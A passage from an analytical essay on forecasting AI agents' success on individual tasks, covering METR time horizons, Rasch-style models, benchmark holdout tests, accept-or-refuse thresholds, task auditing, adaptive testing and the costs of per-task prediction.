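| 8 | 0.4% | 11% |

The two curves agree well for tasks near the horizon. They differ most on long tasks, where the logistic curve predicts many more early successes. Under both curves, agents have a 50% chance of completing a task eight times as long as today's horizon once the horizon has doubled three times, but the curves predict very different dates for the first successes on such tasks.

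Ord's formula has no separate slope parameter, so it fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Judging only by eye, he found that his curve fitted six agents about as well overall as METR's, which has one more parameter.

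Later results fit less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's 50% horizon for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, an 80% chance at 27 minutes would mean a half-life of 84 minutes and only a 9% chance at 4 hours 49 minutes. The logistic formula matches both figures only with a slope of about 0.6. A forecast that kept the slope at 1 would have put the 80% horizon at 72 minutes. The estimates are noisy, though, and METR thought this probably made the upper limit for the 50% horizon, more than 20 hours, too high.

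A missing task feature could produce the same pattern even if Ord is right about each kind of task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 10 hours on 70% of tasks and 21 minutes on the other 30%. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, exactly as METR found. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would forecast 72% and nearly 0% for tasks of the longer length, instead of 50% for both. (Ord mentions a similar effect as one explanation for why people's success rates fall more slowly with length than his formula predicts. A group of people with different abilities has a flatter curve than any one of them.)

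### BRIDGE

Timing people is slow, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human time from agents' results instead. They start with an extension of the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)).

Each task has its own value of the extra number, a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted the formula to results from several benchmarks at once, including METR's tasks. They then fitted a straight line relating the difficulties of METR's tasks to the logarithms of the human times. The line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

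They used this line to convert fitted difficulties on other benchmarks into human times. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first successful human team needed. Two language models that estimated times from the task descriptions ranked the challenges in roughly the right order but overestimated how long they took. Liu and colleagues had excluded the challenges that matter most for forecasting stronger models, those that no model completed, because the formula can't estimate their difficulty reliably.

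BRIDGE works in the opposite direction from a feature model. It estimates a feature of the task from agents' results, so it can't give a difficulty for a task that no agent has attempted. Its use in forecasting is to extend METR's scale to benchmarks that nobody has timed.

Liu and colleagues estimated the trend by taking the best model in each two-month period and converting its ability into human time. This time horizon doubled about every six months and had reached roughly two hours. That growth equals about 1.7 units a year on their ability scale. At that rate, if today's best model has a 50% chance of success on a task with a = 1, the best model a year later would have an 85% chance.

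BRIDGE's and METR's estimates of the growth rate are only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and human completion times to set its scale. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the match between them as independent validation. They also fitted the forecast line to all the models they had, and they do not report testing it on later ones.

### Forecasts from aggregate scores

Forecasters can also predict ability without results for single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method uses the same principle as the Rasch model, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Models from different years have rarely taken the same benchmarks, but they can still be compared through chains of benchmarks that have some models in common. This avoids the problem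 of benchmarks on which every new model scores close to 100%.

Ho and colleagues use the scale to measure progress and forecast future capabilities. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the work, also publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, but BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of benchmarks.

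An aggregate forecast of this kind predicts how capable a model will be, and perhaps its average score on a known benchmark. It can't give different predictions for two tasks in the same benchmark, or predict the average score on new tasks of unknown difficulty. But it predicts the ability of future models from the same kind of evidence as the task-level methods, and both can be wrong if the trend changes.

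Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who had extended the old trend for a year would have predicted about half the actual gain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

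A forecast based on computing power would probably have missed the acceleration too. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, but was very uncertain about that estimate. Until then, newer models had mostly used more computing power, so past data gave forecasters little reason to prefer computing power or release date as a predictor.

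Features might help in a different way, by showing which kinds of task will see faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these areas automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. A feature x, such as how easily someone can check the result, would then need two terms in the forecast:

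log-odds of success = k + g × date − d × x + c × x × date.

The term d × x is the feature's fixed effect on difficulty, and c is its effect on the rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found a sizeable d for messiness between 2023 and 2025, but no sign that c differed from zero. If c is not zero, forecasts from a single trend in ability get steadily worse for some kinds of task.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this is already happening. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. Naam's explanation is that real work is messy and that benchmarks tend to include only tasks a computer can grade. The comparison uses different sets of tasks and covers only a few months, so it is weak evidence about long-run rates. Still, it makes the messiness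 study less reassuring than it seemed, because real research is messier than even the messiest tasks in that study.

The choice of scale is another difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. A trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, and progress that is twice as fast on one may not be twice as fast on the other. Forecasts for single tasks avoid part of this objection, since anyone can score a predicted probability of success against the outcome, but the forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend.

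### The BIG-bench study

In an early study, Ye and colleagues filled gaps quite accurately in a table of scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In an appendix, they tried something closer to forecasting. They hid every result of one very large model and trained on the rest. Predicting this larger model's scores was much harder than filling gaps.

| Hidden results | R² | Typical error (root mean square) |
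|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the typical error for the PaLM model was 27 percentage points. An R² of 0 is what one gets by predicting the hidden model's own average for every task. For the PaLM model that constant forecast would have had an error of about 0.29, hardly worse than the neural network's 0.27. For the GPT-3 model it would have had an error of 0.24, so the network did much better there. (No forecaster would know the average of an unbuilt model, of course, so the comparison favours the constant.)

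Adding a tenth of the hidden model's results to the training data raised the R² to 0.88 for GPT-3 and 0.68 for PaLM. A small number of results from a new model can supply much of the missing information about its ability, as with the assessor that needed only 100 reference answers from each new model.

Neither test used only earlier models to predict later ones. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and the network that predicted its results had trained on models from 2021 and 2022. Ye and colleagues also identified each task by name instead of describing it with features such as length or required knowledge. Their network could learn how scores on a particular task grew with model size, but it had no basis for an informed forecast on a new task.

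### Testing forecasts by release date

The decisive test would put the forecaster in the position of someone at a past date:

1. Choose a cut-off date and discard all results from models released after it.
2. Fit the task difficulties, the weights of the features and the trend in ability to the remaining results.
3. Forecast every later model's chance of success on each task, including tasks that no earlier model attempted.
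4. Average these chances to forecast each later model's score on the whole set.
5. Compare both kinds of forecast with simpler ones, and repeat with other cut-off dates.

The simpler forecasts should include the latest model's average, a log-odds trend in the averages, and a trend in ability that treats all tasks as equally hard. For tasks that earlier models attempted, they should also include a forecast based on each task's past results. If that forecast does as well as the feature model, features are unnecessary for predicting new models on old tasks. A test can measure the full value of features only if both the model and the tasks are new.

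Information from after the cut-off can leak into a forecast in several ways. A task difficulty estimated from all results already reflects the later models' successes. So do features that a researcher chose after seeing which tasks remained hard. If a language model released after the cut-off rates the tasks, its ratings may also reflect its own ability to solve them.

The precision of a test on later models depends more on the number of models than on the number of tasks. An error in the forecast of a model's ability shifts the predictions for all of its tasks in the same direction, so a test with 5,000 tasks and two new models gives only two checks of the trend.

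An error in the assumed trend can quickly offset much of the benefit of using task features. Suppose a forecaster assumes that horizons double every 7 months when they actually double every 3.6. After about nine months, the forecast horizon is too short by a factor of 2.26, or one unit on BRIDGE's scale. For a task with a = 1 and a true success chance of 50%, the forecaster would predict 27%. This error adds 0.05 to the expected Brier score, more than half of the 0.09 gained from knowing task length in the example of short and long tasks.

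None of the studies discussed above ran the full test. Kwa and colleagues came closest, but they tested only the trend, and on earlier models instead of later ones. They fitted the trend to models from 2023 to 2025, using only the longer tasks, and did not report forecasts for single tasks. The fitted trend had a doubling time of 172 days and agreed within the margin of error with the horizons of models going back to 2019. Liu and colleagues fitted their trend to all models, and Ye and colleagues held out models by size. Ge and colleagues did use task features, but they tested new combinations of familiar language models and scaffolds.

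Published horizons allow a rough check of forecasts for a later model. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about seven months after o3. Extrapolating from o3's horizon of 110 minutes gives about 3 hours 40 minutes on the long-run trend and about 5 hours on the faster trend among 2024 models. METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. Both forecasts were reasonable for a single model a few months ahead, and the estimate is too uncertain to show which was better. This check covers only the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, as shown above, was far shorter than a forecast that kept the slope at 1 would have given.

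The evidence that task features help forecast unbuilt models is therefore mainly indirect. The time humans need for a task accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between METR's tasks, and a trend in ability, unlike a trend in average scores, can be applied to a new mix of tasks. These studies don't measure how much accuracy this adds on new tasks after allowing for errors in the trend.

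## Which decisions does a per-task prediction improve, and what does it cost?

A forecast for each task is useful only if it changes what someone does. A company that would give every task to its agent anyway gains nothing from knowing which ones will fail. For some decisions, the agent's average success rate is enough.

### Accepting, refusing or rerouting a task

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and a well-calibrated feature model sorts all 100 into five groups of 20. The user accepts every task whose forecast meets a threshold and refuses the rest.

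| Lowest forecast accepted | Completed in this group | Tasks accepted in total | Failures among accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 17 of 20 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 20 | 100 | 40% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the success rate on accepted tasks against the share of tasks refused. Here it rises from 60% with nothing refused to 95% with 80% refused. A user who tolerates 20% failures can accept 60 tasks, while one who tolerates 5% can accept 20. Someone who knows only the average success rate can't tell which tasks are more likely to fail, so they expect 40% failures whichever tasks they accept.

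In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues rank pairs of a language model and an assessor by the share of questions they can accept while keeping the error rate within 20%, 10% or 5%. On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs did well at 20%, but the share dropped drastically at 10% and below. At limits stricter than 5%, the share was close to zero for every assessor.

The good results at the 20% error tolerance are due in large part to the models' own accuracy. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so it needed little help to reach 80%. If it would have answered half of the refused questions correctly, refusing 17% of all questions was enough. Under the same assumption, reaching 90% means refusing 38%, and the assessor has to find that many doubtful questions. Different pairs also came first at different tolerances, so users should compare assessors at the tolerance they need.

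Strict tolerances are also hard to verify. In the example, one failure among the 20 safest tasks is compatible with a true failure rate between 0.1% and 25%. Even with no failures, it takes 59 accepted tasks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Some tasks look safe in advance but still fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the five wrong answers that one of their best assessors had been most confident would be correct. The questions were short, and many seemed straightforward.

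The right threshold depends on how much a failure loses. If a success gains 1, a failure loses L and a refusal gains 0, accepting a task has a positive expected gain when its chance of success exceeds L/(1 + L). The total gains for the 100 tasks above are as follows.

| Cost of a failure | Accept above | Gain using the average | Gain using the five forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 52 | 52 |
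| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts help only when failures are moderately harmful. If failures do little harm, the user accepts everything with or without the forecasts, and if they do a lot of harm, even the safest group isn't safe enough to accept (the exact threshold is 0.952).

Deciding whether to reroute a task to a stronger, more expensive agent requires a forecast for both agents. Suppose a cheap agent has ability 0 in the Rasch model and an expensive one has ability 2. The expensive agent raises the chance of success by 10 points on a task of difficulty −2 (from 88% to 98%), by 46 points on a task of difficulty 1, and by only 4 points on a task of difficulty 5. A company that reroutes the tasks with the lowest forecasts would therefore spend much of its money on tasks that both agents fail.

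Refusing tasks an agent has no chance of solving also saves the cost of attempting them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

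Predicting the cost of a task is harder. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model's estimates were too low. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, making the estimate cost about a third as much as doing the task.

### Ranking draft tasks for a benchmark

A benchmark designer may want to know which draft tasks are hard before paying for any runs. An average score can't distinguish them, because it implies the same difficulty for every draft.

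Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing their features for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while measuring the tasks' difficulty by running agents takes 100 million, or 25 times as many. They assume ten agent runs per task and 100,000 tokens per run.

They cite Bai and colleagues for the figure of 100,000 tokens per run, but agents in that study often used millions, because an agent sends its whole history back to the language model at every step. At 2 million tokens per run, the ratio would be 500 rather than 25. Most of those tokens are cached input, though, which providers sell at a steep discount, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens.

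Prices give a better comparison. At the SWE-bench Verified price of $0.70 to $1 per task, 1,000 runs would cost $700 to $1,000. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the features would cost $20.

But the two methods aren't equally accurate. At Krsteski and Meyer's rank correlation of 0.40 for familiar benchmarks, about 38% of the drafts predicted to be in the hardest fifth would actually belong there, assuming predictions and difficulties both follow a bell curve. The share would be about 30% on an unseen benchmark and 20% if a designer picked drafts at random.

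Running an agent once on each task might rank the tasks by difficulty better than the features do. Krsteski and Meyer's figures for SWE-bench Verified imply that task difficulties have a standard deviation of about 2.5 on the Rasch scale. If those difficulties follow a bell curve, one run by an agent that completes about half of the tasks would have a rank correlation of nearly 0.7 with difficulty. For 100 tasks, the runs would cost $70 to $100, or use 10 million tokens on Krsteski and Meyer's assumptions. The features still take fewer tokens, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 25.

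Predicting performance from task features is most useful when runs are slow or expensive, when there are thousands of draft tasks, or when the designer has described a task but hasn't yet built the environment and tests needed to run it.

### Auditing tasks

Once agents have attempted a task, a designer can compare its observed difficulty with the prediction. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using the gap to find faulty tasks. If a task is much harder than predicted, it may be impossible or badly graded. If it is much easier, the agents may have seen the solution in training.

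Two examples come from SWE-bench Verified, both bugs in Django that an OpenAI audit had already discussed. Difficulty is measured in standard deviations from the benchmark's mean task difficulty.

| Problem reported by the audit | Success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description lacks necessary information | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| Suspected leak of the solution | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

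Both gaps have the expected sign, but two random gaps would too one time in four. The features also contributed almost nothing, because the predicted difficulty was the same for both tasks and close to the mean. Predicting average difficulty for every task would have given gaps of +1.46 and −0.51.

The gap for the suspected leak isn't unusual. If the prediction errors are bell-shaped and the predictor is about as accurate as it was overall, about 27% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 135, would have a gap below −0.56, and about 30 would have a gap above 1.41. The examples illustrate how an audit might work, but they can't show how many of the tasks it flags would be faulty.

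Checking the tasks that agents fail most often is a strong rival method that uses no features. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the auditors chose their tasks this way, and most of those tasks had flawed tests. A fair comparison of the two methods would have people check the tasks with the largest positive gaps and an equal number with the lowest success rates, without knowing which method had selected each task.

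Better features could make the gaps less useful for this purpose. If a rubric records that a task's description is vague, the model will predict that the task is hard, and the gap that would have revealed the missing information will shrink.

### Testing a new agent cheaply

To find out how good a new agent is, one could run it on a whole benchmark. Adaptive testing, which comes from educational testing, is meant to need fewer tasks. Ge and colleagues apply it to SWE-bench Verified:

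1. Start from a guess at the agent's ability, the sum of the abilities of its language model and its scaffold as estimated from other agents.
2. Pick the task with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success at the current estimate of ability.
3. Run the agent on that task and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

If an agent has probability p of completing a task, p(1 − p) measures how much the result is expected to reveal about its ability. A task with even odds is expected to reveal nearly three times as much as one the agent has a 90% chance of completing.

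Ge and colleagues tested this on 30 held-out agents whose language models and scaffolds each appeared elsewhere in the data. Before any testing, the initial guess was off by an average of 0.79, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success on a task into a forecast of 31% or 69%. A method that started from a vague guess and tested agents on random tasks needed about 10 tasks to match that accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

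The head start therefore saves about ten runs, or $7 to $10. Stopping after 40 tasks instead of running all 500 saves more than $300, regardless of how one picks the 40. Neither saving depends on task features, because the task difficulties come from earlier agents' results. Features would matter only for tasks that no agent had attempted.

If all one wants is the agent's average on the benchmark, there is an even simpler method, which is to run the agent on a random sample and take its success rate. With 50 tasks, the mean error is about 5.6 percentage points for an agent that completes half of them and 4.5 points for one that completes 80%. (The success rate in an adaptive test can't be used this way, because the test keeps choosing tasks with nearly even odds.)

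Researchers have tried to improve on the random sample. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 selected questions from the roughly 14,000 in MMLU are enough to estimate a language model's score accurately. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method could use complete results from some models but only 50 results from each model it had to score. In one test, the models were divided between these two groups at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half and had to score the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

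| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Method from *tinyBenchmarks* (GP-IRT), 50 items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW), 50 random items | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression uses the older models' results to estimate how performance on the 50 items relates to the full score. It works well for similar models but fails badly for stronger ones, probably because the data used to fit it included no such high scores. New models are often stronger than the older ones, so the second column is usually the relevant one. Ge and colleagues' test resembles the first column, since their held-out agents combined familiar parts.

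Zhang and colleagues also state that a plain average with twice the data beats every other method, even for similar models. Their results support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where regression on 50 items had a mean error of 2.9 points and a plain average of 100 items had 3.3.

The corrected average is the only method that beat the plain average of 50 items in both tests. It starts from the success rate on the sample and adjusts for whether the sample was easier than the rest of the benchmark:

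estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (mean forecast outside the sample − mean forecast inside it),

where n is the size of the sample and N that of the benchmark. Suppose an agent completes 60% of 50 sampled tasks out of 500, and the forecasts average 64% inside the sample and 58% outside it. The sample was too easy, so the estimate is 60 − 0.9 × 6 = 54.6%. If the forecasts are useless, the correction averages out to about zero, so they do little harm.

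Zhang and colleagues make these forecasts from other models' results on each item, but a feature model could make them instead. By their formula, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by up to ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For calibrated forecasts, ρ² equals the Brier skill score. Al-Haque and Johnson's model had a skill score of about 0.41 in familiar repositories. With that score, 50 tasks would give an estimate about as precise as 80 tasks without the forecasts, saving about 30 runs per agent, or $20 to $30.

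*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) estimates a language model's average score on a benchmark without running it, using the model's scores on other benchmarks. With five known scores, half of the predictions were within 3.93 points of the actual score. The researchers chose those five benchmarks using the same table of scores they tested the predictions on, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. When they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data that predated them, the median error was 4.83 points. Like other forecasts from aggregate scores, these predictions can't help someone choose between tasks, but they may be enough for a buyer comparing overall scores.

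### Running costs

Per-task prediction requires labeling every new task, and the labels depend on the grader. Ge and colleagues compared language models as graders of 12 of their 15 rubric features. On GSO, their combined predictor had an AUC of 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the predictor did slightly better with GPT-5.4. If a grading model is withdrawn, a forecaster may therefore have to grade all the old tasks again with another model and refit the predictor.

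Results for single tasks are often harder to get than labels. Ge and colleagues point out that many major agent benchmarks don't publish single-task results. Producing them can be expensive. Al-Haque and Johnson's data contain about 220,000 runs, which would cost roughly $150,000 to $220,000 at the price of SWE-bench Verified runs.

These results also go out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An assessor trained on one of the early models would greatly underestimate the later models' pass rates, however well it ranked the tasks. The Rasch model is easier to update, because re-estimating a new agent's ability takes only a few dozen runs. The task difficulties also need refitting if new agents improve faster on some kinds of task than on others.

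If a success is worth $5 and a failure costs $5, the assessor would recover these costs after roughly 3,500 to 5,000 tasks. In the earlier example with equal stakes, using the five forecasts raised the gain from 20 to 36 per 100 tasks. That is worth $0.80 per task, or $0.60 after paying $0.20 for the features, while collecting 3,000 results to train the assessor would cost $2,100 to $3,000. A company that replaces its agent before breaking even, and has to collect the results again, would have done better with the average score.
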